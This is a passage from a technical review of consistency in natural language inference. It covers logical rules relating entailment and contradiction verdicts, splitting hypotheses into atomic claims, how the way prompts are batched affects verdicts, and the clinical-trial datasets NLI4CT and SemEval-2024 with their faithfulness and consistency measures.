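The last four rules restate the restrictions on shared-premise pairs in reverse, inferring how the hypotheses relate from the two verdicts. The rules omit an important case, which is that if P entails both H1 and H2, then H1 cannot contradict H2, at least when P is possible. SNLI normally has only one entailed hypothesis for each caption, so it has almost no examples to test this.

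### The reading that Blanck and colleagues favor

Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the classifier better, though they add that the results do not fully separate the two readings. Their first evidence is in the first two rows of the table, where the classifier's labels satisfied the strict reading's rule in 79.5% of cases and the existential import rule in 99.6%. But the existential import rule could not have scored lower, because it allows either contradiction or neutral for the swapped pair, while the strict reading's rule allows only contradiction.

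Rules that each exclude only the label "contradiction" make a fairer comparison. The classifier complied in 97.6% and 95.6% of cases with two such rules that are valid only with existential import, and in 91.3% and 88.3% of cases with two that are valid only on the strict reading. Compliance is still higher for the rules that need existential import, but by a much smaller margin.

Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the readings agree on every rule in the table as long as each sentence could be true in some situation, and ordinary captions nearly always could. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false of two running dogs but could be true of other pets. For such pairs, both existential import and the strict reading require contradiction to be symmetric, so existential import can't justify the classifier's neutral labels on 20.1% of swapped contradictions.

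Unclear reference is a more likely cause. Blanck and colleagues read 50 of the pairs that changed from contradiction to neutral. In half of them, the swap produced a premise about "the man" and a hypothesis about "a man", or a similar mismatch. Such mismatches appeared in only 8 of 50 pairs that the classifier labeled contradictory in both orders. The training data also made a difference. On the same 3,237 swapped pairs, before any filtering, the classifier predicted contradiction for 76.2%, while a version trained with sentences from Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1 predicted it for 83.7%.

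High compliance also doesn't show that the classifier reasons from one pair to the next. When P entails H and H contradicts Z, it predicted that P contradicts Z in 98.3% of cases. When P is instead neutral toward H, P need not contradict Z, but the classifier still predicted a contradiction in 87.1% of cases. Blanck and colleagues note that a hypothesis tends to keep its label when it reappears with a new premise. A version of the classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored about 70 out of 100 on SNLI, compared with 90.7 for the full model.

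### If "entailment" means "most likely true"

All three readings use a strict definition of entailment, but many annotators do not. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the strict definition with the one from the first Recognizing Textual Entailment competition, which asks whether a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". For example, if the premise is that a woman is cutting a tomato and the hypothesis is that she is slicing it, many people would label the pair entailment because she probably is, but under the strict definition it is neutral because she might be cutting the tomato into cubes.

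Rules that pass through an intermediate sentence can fail on this looser reading. "A penguin is standing on a rock" entails "A bird is standing on a rock". If a bird is standing on a rock, it is probably an animal that can fly, but the penguin caption rules this out.

The rules for shared-premise pairs are safer, provided the relation between the hypotheses is exact. Suppose entailment means a probability above 0.9 given the premise, and contradiction means one below 0.1. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive hypotheses add to at most 1, so if one is above 0.9, the other must be below 0.1. If H1 strictly entails H2, H2 is at least as probable as H1. All the restrictions on shared-premise pairs therefore still hold. They fail when the relation is only probable, as with the bird and the animal that can fly.

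A small check by Blanck and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. Two of them labeled 100 pairs without knowing which labels to expect. Twenty of these pairs joined the first and last sentences of a chain, and for 5 of the 20, the label they agreed on broke a rule that holds on both the strict and the existential import readings. In one case, the caption described a man and a woman jumping into water, and the final hypothesis was "They are completely dry". Under the rule, the label should have been contradiction, but both annotators chose neutral, perhaps because people in mid-air can still be dry.

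### Whether both sentences describe the same event

Bowman and colleagues recognized that both ways of handling events have problems. If two sentences may describe different events, almost no sentences contradict each other unless one makes a sweeping claim about everything or nothing. If they must describe the same event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". The SNLI workers knew that both sentences described the same photo, so they could assume a shared event.

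SICK, an earlier dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs that also came from captions, gave its annotators no such guidance. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found 611 pairs whose human labels break the symmetry rule, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would break it too. In 603 of these pairs, annotators chose contradiction in one order and neutral in the other. Some of the sentences were ungrammatical or made no sense, but a major cause was unclear reference. "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" contradicts "A fearful little boy is on the ground" only if both are about the same boy.

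The opposite problem arises when models trained on SNLI and similar datasets meet texts about different things. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a test called RefNLI to measure this in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, searched Wikipedia for related passages, and had an NLI model judge each claim against the sentences in those passages. They drew 1,143 pairs from the cases where the model predicted entailment or contradiction even though the sentence came from the wrong page, and labeled them by hand. They judged 905 neutral, 66 contradictory, 37 entailed, and 135 ambiguous because the reference was unclear.

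One neutral pair consisted of the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal and a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place. The NLI model classified the pair as a contradiction.

Chen and colleagues trained T5-large, a Google language model, on five NLI datasets and tested it on RefNLI. It found 92% of the true contradictions, but only 16% of its contradiction verdicts were correct. The paper's figure of more than 80% false contradictions is therefore the share of contradiction verdicts that were wrong, not the share of all pairs. The figure also comes from pairs that a similar model had already misclassified, so it would probably be lower on ordinary search results. When they trained T5-large on SNLI alone, only 8% of its contradiction verdicts were correct. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google chatbot model, 37% were correct, but it found only 59% of the true contradictions.

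Chen and colleagues also removed entailment and contradiction examples from the training data when the two sentences had few words in common, since such labels often depend on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. The share of correct contradiction verdicts rose only from 16% to 20%, but T5-large recognized 69% of the neutral pairs, up from 54%.

For shared-premise pairs, applying a valid rule can overturn a correct verdict if the NLI model wrongly treats both hypotheses as describing the same event. Suppose a news report describes one boat that sank in the Pacific and another that sank in the Atlantic. The report entails both "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic". A model that treats these as one event will label the two hypotheses contradictory. A program that relies on this label will then reject one of the two correct entailment verdicts.

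### Hypotheses that only look exclusive

Sentences about the same person or event can also seem incompatible when they are not. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if she buys it for her coworkers as part of her job. A premise describing this arrangement would entail both hypotheses.

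The paper tests whether language models can find such explanations. It uses MultiNLI pairs, each labeled by 100 people, for which contradiction was the most common label. On average, only 62% of the annotators chose it. For example, 70 of 100 saw a contradiction between "The National Football League semifinals are set" and a statement that people were unable to disclose the dates. The two are compatible if the organizers had fixed the dates but had to keep them secret.

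The judge, a language model called Gemma 4 31B, found contradictions in 195 of the pairs. Thirteen models then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each pair. An explanation succeeded if the judge found that it did not contradict the premise and that the two together entailed the hypothesis. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol did best, succeeding on 62.6% of the pairs. On 79 explanations where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them 82.3% of the time.

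The 62.6% is not an estimate of how many contradiction labels are wrong overall, because the test deliberately used disputed pairs and some explanations change what a sentence means. One premise mentions a man who donates "a lot not everything" of some material, and 89 annotators said that this contradicts "He donates all of the material". The paper reconciles the two sentences by taking "all of the material" to mean all that he had, even if it was less than the recipients needed. Few readers would understand it that way. The coffee and football examples can be reconciled by adding a fact that the two sentences leave out, without reinterpreting either one.

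The cost of enforcing a false rule depends on how often the supposed conflicts are real. Suppose a classifier says that a premise entails two hypotheses, and a program changes one verdict because another model has called the hypotheses mutually exclusive. Let r be the share of these cases where the hypotheses really are exclusive, and assume that exactly one verdict is then correct. Let s be the share of those cases where the program changes the wrong verdict and so fixes the error. Each success adds one correct verdict, and each failure removes one. In the remaining cases the hypotheses are compatible. If both verdicts were correct there, every change removes one. The average gain per case is

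r · s − r · (1 − s) − (1 − r) = 2rs − 1

The program helps only if r times s is above one half. If it correctly identifies which verdict is wrong 80% of the time, at least 62.5% of the supposed conflicts must be real for it to avoid doing harm.

### Whether explicit negation is safe

A defender of consistency rules can reply that some of them hold on almost any reading of the labels, especially the rule for a hypothesis and its negation. That rule follows from the definitions on all three readings that Blanck and colleagues consider, because on each of them "P contradicts H" means the same as "P entails not-H". It also holds on the "most likely true" reading, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

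However, Blanck and colleagues did not test this rule on their classifier, so their results don't show whether actual verdicts follow it. The definitions also apply to logical negation, which the English word "not" does not always express. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, point out that SICK labels "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" as neutral. If the sentences may be about two different women, this label is correct, and a photo of one woman with a bag and another without would entail both sentences.

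Kalouli and colleagues also had 12 graduate students relabel 224 SICK pairs and rate how easily a computer could judge each one. The students gave high ratings to pairs such as "Nobody is holding a hedgehog" and "Someone is holding a hedgehog". These sentences are complementary if they describe the same scene, because "nobody" covers everyone in it. To negate the sentence about the bag in the same way, a program would have to write "No woman is carrying a bag" instead of inserting "not".

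## One hypothesis split into its separate claims: a 2025 test of language models

A hypothesis often makes several claims. "Two men cut grass by hand" states how many people there are, who they are, what they are doing and how. The whole hypothesis entails each of these claims, so only some combinations of verdicts on the claims and the whole are consistent. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) used this constraint to test the consistency of six language models.

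### A full example

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street. The hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand", and the gold label is contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger split the hypothesis into six claims, which they call atoms, and label how each one relates to the premise.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | Entailment |
| There are two people who are men. | Contradiction |
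| There are people cutting. | Entailment |
| There are people cutting grass. | Entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass. | Entailment |
| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | Contradiction |

Either of the two contradicted claims is enough to rule out the hypothesis. Some of the entailment labels are loose. "There are people cutting grass" would be neutral under the strict definition of entailment, because people riding a mower down a street may not be cutting any grass.

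The splits follow a tradition in logic that treats an action as an object with properties. "The juggler performs at a party" becomes

∃x ∃e (Juggler(x) ∧ Perform(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ ∃y (Party(y) ∧ At(e, y)))

In words, there is a juggler x and a performance e, x carries out e, and e takes place at a party. Each condition then becomes a short English sentence.

### Rules that link the claims to the whole

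Suppose a hypothesis H means exactly what its claims mean together. The set of situations where H is true is then the overlap of the claims' sets. The premise P's set lies inside this overlap exactly when it lies inside every claim's set, so P entails H if and only if it entails every claim. If P's set lies entirely outside one claim's set, it also lies outside the overlap, so P contradicts H if it contradicts any claim.

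The converse of the second rule fails. Suppose the premise is "The child is holding a single toy" and the hypothesis is "The child is holding a ball and a doll". The toy could be a ball or a doll, so each claim is neutral. But the child can't be holding both, so the premise contradicts the whole hypothesis.

| Labels of the claims | Possible labels of the whole |
|---|---|
| All entailment | Entailment |
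| At least one contradiction | Contradiction |
| No contradiction, at least one neutral | Neutral or contradiction |

Srikanth and Rudinger's rules don't allow for the last possibility. They require a contradicted hypothesis to have at least one contradicted claim, so a model that judged the toy example correctly would count as inconsistent. Such cases are probably rare among short captions, but the published rates don't count them separately.

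Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. If a photo shows a man in red and a woman in blue, it entails "There is a man" and "Someone is wearing blue", but not "A man is wearing blue". In the logical formula, the shared variable x shows that both claims are about the same person, but separate English sentences can drop this link. Srikanth and Rudinger found that lost references caused some of the conflicts in their results.

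If the list of claims is incomplete, P can entail every claim on it without entailing H. The rule for contradiction still holds, because contradicting any one claim is enough to contradict H.

### How the test worked

Srikanth and Rudinger gave Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, handwritten examples of good splits. The model then split 1,000 random hypotheses from the SNLI test set into 3,263 claims. The researchers checked 50 splits for missing information and found 49 complete. The other split, of "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city", left out that the movie is in the city.

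Each of the six models first judged the whole hypothesis against the premise. It then judged whether the hypothesis entails each claim, and the test excluded the claims it rejected. Finally, it judged each remaining claim against the premise separately. Every judgment used the same prompt, which included 12 solved SNLI examples.

In the table, "agreement" is the share of hypotheses for which the verdict on the whole hypothesis and the verdicts on its claims satisfied Srikanth and Rudinger's rules. The last column gives the accuracy when a program computes the verdict on the whole hypothesis from the verdicts on its claims.

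| Model | Accuracy on the whole | Agreement | Agreement if whole right | Agreement if whole wrong | Accuracy computed from claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
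| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 74.9% |

The most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, was not the most consistent. All six models were less consistent when their verdict on the whole hypothesis was wrong, so a conflict between that verdict and those on the separate claims is some evidence of an error. But most verdicts on whole hypotheses were right, and many of these also conflicted with the verdicts on the claims. The rates for GPT-4o imply about 121 conflicts per 1,000 hypotheses, and the verdict on the whole hypothesis was correct in about 92 of them.

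Some conflicts came from the test itself. In one example, the premise describes a man cycling down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is "The man is riding on the sidewalk". GPT-4o correctly judged this neutral. But it wrongly decided that the hypothesis does not entail "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk", so the test left out that claim. The premise entailed all the remaining claims, which made the neutral verdict look inconsistent. Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 of GPT-4o's conflicts and found that it had wrongly rejected a claim in six.

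They also suggest two reasons why single claims can be harder to judge than the whole hypothesis. SNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so the whole hypothesis tends to express that label strongly, while each claim contributes only part of that effect. The claims also use phrasing that is rare in SNLI, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich".

### Which verdict to trust in a conflict

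A program can remove every conflict by computing the verdict on the whole hypothesis from the verdicts on its claims. This lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 8.5 points. The computed verdict differed from the model's direct verdict only where there was a conflict, so the entire loss came from those cases. For GPT-4o, the published rates imply that the program corrected about 26 wrong verdicts and changed about 92 correct ones to wrong.

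Strict rules magnify errors on single claims because one mistake is enough to prevent an entailment verdict. Suppose a premise entails three claims, and a model recognizes each with a probability of 0.9. If its errors are independent, it recognizes all three only 73% of the time.

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) found this pattern with a small DeBERTa model trained on single claims. Huang's program split hypotheses less finely, so 89% of the hypotheses in the SNLI test set had only one claim. The table covers the 881 hypotheses with two claims and the 149 with three.

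| Method | Accuracy, two claims | Accuracy, three claims | Entailments found, three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole directly | 88.4% | 89.3% | 20 of 29 |
| Apply the strict rules | 77.1% | 77.9% | 6 of 29 |
| Add up the probabilities | 80.6% | 82.6% | 13 of 29 |

The last method adds up each label's probabilities across the claims and picks the label with the highest total. It is less sensitive to single errors, but it can break the rules. If two claims each have an entailment probability of 0.9 and a contradiction probability of 0.1, and a third has the reverse, the totals are 1.9 for entailment and 1.1 for contradiction. The method picks entailment even though the model judged one claim contradicted. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang reports higher accuracies for this method, 85.9% and 86.6%, but direct judgment is still more accurate.

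*Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, by Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, describes another advantage of judging claims separately. When fixed rules derive the overall verdict from the verdicts on the parts, those verdicts are the actual reasons for it. An explanation that a model writes afterwards may not give the actual reasons. Training may also reduce the accuracy lost by judging claims separately. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) presents JEDI, a model trained to extract the claims and judge them together, and reports competitive accuracy on data like its training data.

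Results on checking answers against reference texts are mixed. *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges* compared a prompt that splits an answer into claims with an equally detailed prompt that judges the answer as a whole. Across four model families, judging the whole answer did better on two of three datasets, mainly because it was better at spotting incomplete answers. Splitting did slightly better on the third.

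The alternative is to keep the verdict on the whole hypothesis and correct the claims. GPT-4o's results support this, because its verdict on the whole was right in about three quarters of the conflicts. But the rules fully determine the correction only when the whole is entailed, since every claim must then be entailed too. If the whole is contradicted or neutral, the rules don't determine which claim to change. Srikanth and Rudinger report no accuracy for the SNLI claims, so we can't tell from their results how often such corrections would be right.

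### When new information changes a conclusion

The strict rules do not apply in defeasible inference, where new information can strengthen or weaken a conclusion without settling it. People sitting around a table may be having a work meeting, but this becomes less likely once we learn that they are toddlers. Srikanth and Rudinger used a dataset of SNLI pairs labeled neutral, each with an extra sentence called an update. The task is to decide whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely.

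In one example, a person is sweeping the sidewalk near a trash truck, and the hypothesis is "The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled". The update is "The person is wearing a city uniform". One of the researchers scored its effect on each claim from −2 (strongly weakens) to +2 (strongly strengthens):

- The person is a garbage man: +2
- The person is sweeping up a spill: +2
- The can has spilled: +1
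- There is a can: 0

The critical claims are those that score most strongly in the direction of the overall label, here the first two. They show which inference the example mainly tests. An update can also strengthen one claim and weaken another, so no simple rule gives its effect on the whole hypothesis.

GPT-4o was right on 92.6% of the whole hypotheses, 83.5% of the critical claims and 77.2% of all claims. These figures are not fully comparable, because "no effect" was a possible answer only for claims. When GPT-4o got the critical claims wrong, it was still right about the whole hypothesis 75.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% when it got them right. Srikanth and Rudinger see this as a reason to doubt how robust its reasoning is.

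The test also measured inferential consistency, which is how reliably a model handles the same claim in different contexts. All the models correctly judged that "The people are tall" becomes more likely if two men can easily touch the top of a train. Several failed to make the same judgment about hikers whose long legs stepped across several logs at once.

To calculate the measure, Srikanth and Rudinger group examples that share a critical claim and find the share θ that a model gets right in each group. Inferential consistency is the probability that two examples drawn from the same group are both right or both wrong:

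I = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

E is the average over groups. A group with three of four examples right contributes 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Scores ranged from 74.5% for Llama 3 8B to 88.7% for GPT-4o.

These scores reveal little beyond accuracy. If a model has accuracy A and its errors fall at random across groups of n examples, its expected score is

A² + (1 − A)² + 2A(1 − A)/n

The dataset has 1,761 usable examples and 349 distinct critical claims, or about five examples per claim. With n = 5, the formula gives 74.5% for Llama 3 8B and 89.0% for GPT-4o, and its results are within half a point of the published scores for all eight models. The comparison is rough because the real groups vary in size, but it gives no sign that errors cluster around particular claims.

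### Judging several hypotheses in one prompt

Srikanth and Rudinger's models judged each claim separately, but a language model can also judge several hypotheses in one prompt. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs each contract with the same 17 hypotheses. Their preliminary experiment used 30 contracts and Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model. The two methods gave different verdicts on 87 of the 510 contract-hypothesis pairs, but the number of correct verdicts differed by only four. Each method was right on more than 30 pairs where the other was wrong.

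The main experiment covered ten models and one target hypothesis for each of 30 other contracts. Eight models were more accurate on the target when they judged all 17 hypotheses and gave the target's verdict first than when they judged the target alone. One was less accurate and one was equally accurate. When the models gave the target's verdict last, only six were more accurate than with the target alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.9% with the target alone, 87.8% with it first and 76.7% with it last. With only 30 contracts, most of these differences are uncertain.

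Random variation explains part of the change, but probably not all of it. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 12 identical prompts the same way for 29 of the 30 targets. When the 12 prompts varied in which hypotheses they showed and which verdicts they requested, its answers stayed the same for only 23 targets.

Accuracy results are also mixed for models that grade answers against a list of criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate than judging the whole list at once. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Luna was only 0.5 points less accurate when it judged the whole list at once, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points worse to 0.8 points better.

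Even identical questions can get different answers within one request. *JevBench* (2026) tested OpenThai-SystemOne, a model that processes all the questions as one sequence, so earlier questions can affect later answers. When the same question appeared twice, the two answers matched in only 67% of tests.

Agreement can be much higher when a model writes out its verdicts on the parts before judging the whole. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether chatbot responses broke any of 57 rules. A response breaks the set if it breaks any rule, so the overall verdict follows from the separate ones. When the models judged every rule and then the whole set in one prompt, the overall verdict almost always matched the separate ones. When they judged each rule in a separate prompt, the combined result conflicted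 with the overall verdict in roughly 40% to 80% of cases. In one such case, a chatbot had recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

The models usually found fewer violations when they saw all the rules together than when they checked each rule separately. Liao and colleagues call this leniency, but they had no correct answers to compare with, so the separate verdicts may instead have been too strict. Even if a model wrongly reports a violation of each rule only 2% of the time, 57 separate verdicts will include at least one false alarm 68% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

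Two studies trained models to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole set matched the result of its separate verdicts, and conflicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models to judge each criterion in a list as they would judge it alone. For Qwen3-8B, agreement between the joint and separate judgments rose from 77.4% to 91.4% on questions about scientific research. Both methods treat the separate verdicts as the standard, although when GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted on SNLI, its verdict on the whole hypothesis was usually the correct one.

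## Why models judge near-identical statements alike: clinical trial reports

For NLI4CT, a dataset about breast cancer trials, experts wrote a true statement and then reworked it into a false one, whereas SNLI workers wrote three separate hypotheses for each caption. NLI4CT's true and false statements often share nearly all their words, and models often give both the same label. Results on this dataset and its 2024 successor suggest several causes.

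### How the experts wrote the statements

In *NLI4CT*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register of trials, and divided each report into four sections: eligibility criteria, treatment, results and adverse events. A premise is one of these sections, or the same section from two reports if the statement compares two trials.

Four experts, including organizers of clinical trials, wrote the statements. An expert first wrote a statement that follows from the section, preferably one that a reader can check only by combining several lines. The expert then changed words or phrases to make it false, keeping the style and length similar so that they would not reveal the label. This produced 2,400 statements, half of them true, with 1,700 for training, 200 for development and 500 for testing. Three volunteers later relabeled 100 test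 statements and matched the gold labels 85% of the time on average.

The dataset has only two labels, entailment and contradiction, so a statement that the report leaves open has no correct label. *NLI4CT* tests GPT-3.5 with instructions to answer "Contradiction" whenever the statement does not follow from the report, which gives contradicted and open statements the same label. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a later study of inference about clinical trials, uses three labels.

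Alissa and Abdulah (2023), in *JUST-KM at SemEval-2023 Task 7*, show one pair from the dataset. Both statements claim that a trial accepts adults with confirmed invasive cancer in both breasts. The first gives the stage of the cancer as T3 N1 M0 and the second as T1 N1 M1. T describes the size of the tumor, N its spread to nearby lymph nodes, and M its spread to distant parts of the body. The trial accepts two ranges:

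- T1 with N1–3 and M0
- T2–4 with N0–3 and M0

The first statement is true because T3 N1 M0 falls in the second range. The second is false because neither range includes M1. Of the two changed digits, only the one after M matters, since the trial would also accept T1 N1 M0.

These two statements are not mutually exclusive, because another trial could accept both groups of patients. A model that marks both as entailed is wrong about one of them, but its answers are logically consistent. We know the labels are opposite only because we know how the experts wrote the pair.

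Other pairs are mutually exclusive. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *THiFLY Research at SemEval-2023 Task 7*, describe two statements about heart-related adverse events, one that the events occurred in both trials and the other that they occurred only in the secondary trial. Their models tended to give such pairs the same verdict.

### How often both statements get the same verdict

Scores from a 2023 competition on this dataset give a lower limit for some systems. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 7*, report precision and recall for each entry. Recall is the share of true statements that a system marks as entailed, and precision is the share of its entailment verdicts that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

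F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

One entry gave GPT-3.5 a few solved examples and had a recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.523. The test set had 250 true and 250 false statements, so the model must have marked about 242 of the true ones and 221 of the false ones as entailed. If the statements form 250 true-false pairs, the model marked both statements as entailed in at least 213 of them (242 + 221 − 250).

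This system predicted entailment so often that it would have given most pairs the same verdict even if their wording had been very different. Several other entries also favored entailment, and F1 does little to penalize this. A system that always answers entailment has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667 with only 50% accuracy. Most of the 2023 entries did not clearly beat that F1.

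### Separate scores and small edits

An ordinary classifier scores each statement separately, so its input doesn't show which digit or word the expert changed. Some competition entries compared the two statements, which changes the task considerably.

The change is also a tiny part of the input. According to Zhou and colleagues, a training statement averages about 20 words and its premise about 166, so changing two words alters about 1% of the text. A neural network can react strongly to one word only if training has adjusted its weights for this. To judge the tumor pair correctly, the model must connect the digit after M with one line of the eligibility criteria.

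Models trained on 1,700 statements learned few such connections that carried over to new trials. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical texts, reached an F1 of 0.96 on the training statements but only 0.644 on the test statements. It learned to separate the training pairs, probably by memorizing them.

Long reports are another possible cause. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, and many premises exceed this limit, especially when they cover two trials. If truncation removes the decisive line, the model can't use it to tell the statements apart. To test whether irrelevant text was the problem, Jullien and colleagues gave the models only the lines the experts marked as evidence. BioBERT's F1 rose slightly to 0.667, but its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.6%, so finding the right line was not its main difficulty.

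However, the size of an edit does not determine its effect. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) tested SOLAR, a language model with about 10 billion parameters, on a trial with a 21-day treatment cycle. The model wrongly accepted the statement that the cycle lasted 30 days. Of the other numbers tested from 26 to 34, it accepted only 28 and 31.

All three accepted numbers are lengths of a month. The researchers suggest that the model confused numbers that have similar meanings in other contexts. But when they changed the number in the trial report instead of in the statement, the model accepted the statement every time, even when the new number made no sense. The problem appeared only when the prompt included two solved examples.

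### Arithmetic

Some statements require a calculation to check. Zhou and colleagues give the example "A total of 32 patients in the primary trial had Diarrhoea". The report lists no cases among 213 patients in one group and 32 among 416 in the other, so a reader has to add the two counts. A model could get this example right just by finding the number 32, but that would not work if the groups had 12 and 20 cases.

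To measure the effect of numbers, Jullien and colleagues separated the test statements that contained a number or a word such as "more" or "fewer" from the rest. These statements made up 62% of the test set. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Numerical statements | Other statements |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.493 | 0.664 |
| RoBERTa | 0.463 | 0.676 |
| BioBERT | 0.588 | 0.686 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.562 | 0.635 |

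All four models did worse on numerical statements, but some of these, such as statements about tumor stages, require matching codes and ranges rather than calculation. The models in *NLI4CT* also did best on average on the adverse events section, even though Zhou and colleagues note that statements about adverse events generally need the most calculation. BERT's F1 was 0.649 on that section, compared with 0.537 on trial results.

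Still, adding a model that handled numbers better helped. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their main network did poorly on numerical statements, so they added SciFive, a language model trained on biomedical texts. In cross-validation, SciFive scored 0.728 on adverse events, while the three versions of the main network scored 0.708 or 0.709. When the combined system judged statements one at a time, removing SciFive lowered its F1 from 0.776 to 0.753.

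### Verdicts without the premise

A model can also base its verdict on the statement alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses of ten datasets without their premises. On six of the ten, it beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. On SNLI, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with the baseline's 34.3%.

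Individual words explain part of this. For a word w and a label l, Poliak and colleagues calculate

p(l | w) = number of hypotheses with w and label l / number of hypotheses with w

When a word in the hypothesis makes one label very likely, as "not" does for contradiction in SNLI, a classifier can rely on the word and ignore the premise. It then gives the same label to two hypotheses that share the word, even if their correct labels differ.

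The experts removed many such cues from NLI4CT by rewriting true statements, but some remained. In the 2023 competition, the team Clemson NLP reached an F1 of 0.584 using only the statements. When Jullien and colleagues gave BERT only the statements, it reached 0.626, higher than the 0.528 it reached when it was also given the trial reports.

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the cues had very little effect, because a system that always answers entailment gets an F1 score of 0.667, higher than either statement-only result. But that system's accuracy is only 50%, while BERT's was 60.6% without the reports and 55.0% with them. The 60.6% was not just luck, since accuracy stayed between 57% and 61% from the second of the ten versions saved during training onward.

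No one has identified the cues. In the test set, "not", "more", "group" and "cohort" were unevenly distributed between true and false statements. In the training set, they were evenly distributed or skewed the other way, so BERT could not have learned the test set's pattern from it.

When a model gives both statements in a pair the same verdict, exactly one verdict is right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. To get above 50% overall, it must give some pairs different verdicts and usually get them the right way round. BERT's accuracy of 60.6% means 303 correct verdicts out of 500, so it must have ordered 53 more pairs correctly than incorrectly. Cues in the words that both statements share push both verdicts the same way and cannot raise accuracy on these pairs, so the cues that raised BERT's accuracy above 50% must lie in the parts that the experts changed.

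Another dataset in the 2018 study also has near-identical hypotheses with opposite labels. Its premises contain an ambiguous pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypotheses replace the pronoun with "dogs" or "people". The hypothesis-only classifier was right 49.95% of the time, no better than guessing, and the best published result with the premises was 49.5%. The paired design had removed the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, and the models of the time had no other way to find the answer.

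### Altered statements and two new measures

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used ChatGPT to rewrite the test statements for a second competition, *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, and had people correct the results. They also added medical definitions to some statements. The test set contained the 500 original statements and 5,000 altered ones. The examples come from a true statement that a treatment plan lasts 14 days.

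| Alteration | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added definition | 1,500 | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement |
| Paraphrase | 1,500 | The plan "has a duration of 14 days" |
| Contradiction | 1,500 | The plan "spans an entire year" |
| Numerical paraphrase | 224 | The plan "lasts 2 weeks" |
| Numerical contradiction | 276 | The plan "lasts a total of 3 hours" |

The numerical types have fewer examples because many statements contain no suitable number and reviewers discarded poor rewrites. The training set contains no altered statements, to keep models from learning their patterns from it, but some teams created similar examples for training.

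The competition used two new measures. Let f be 1 if the model answers entailment and 0 if it answers contradiction, and let o be an original statement and a its altered version. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when it should:

faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ |f(o) − f(a)|

The sum covers the N altered statements whose correct label differs from that of the original, and only if the model judged the original correctly. Consistency is the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same when it should:

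consistency = (1/N) · Σ (1 − |f(o) − f(a)|)

Here the sum covers the altered statements whose correct label matches the original's, whether or not the model judged the original correctly.

Suppose a model judges three true statements, along with a paraphrase and a contradiction of each.

| Original | Paraphrase | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
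| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

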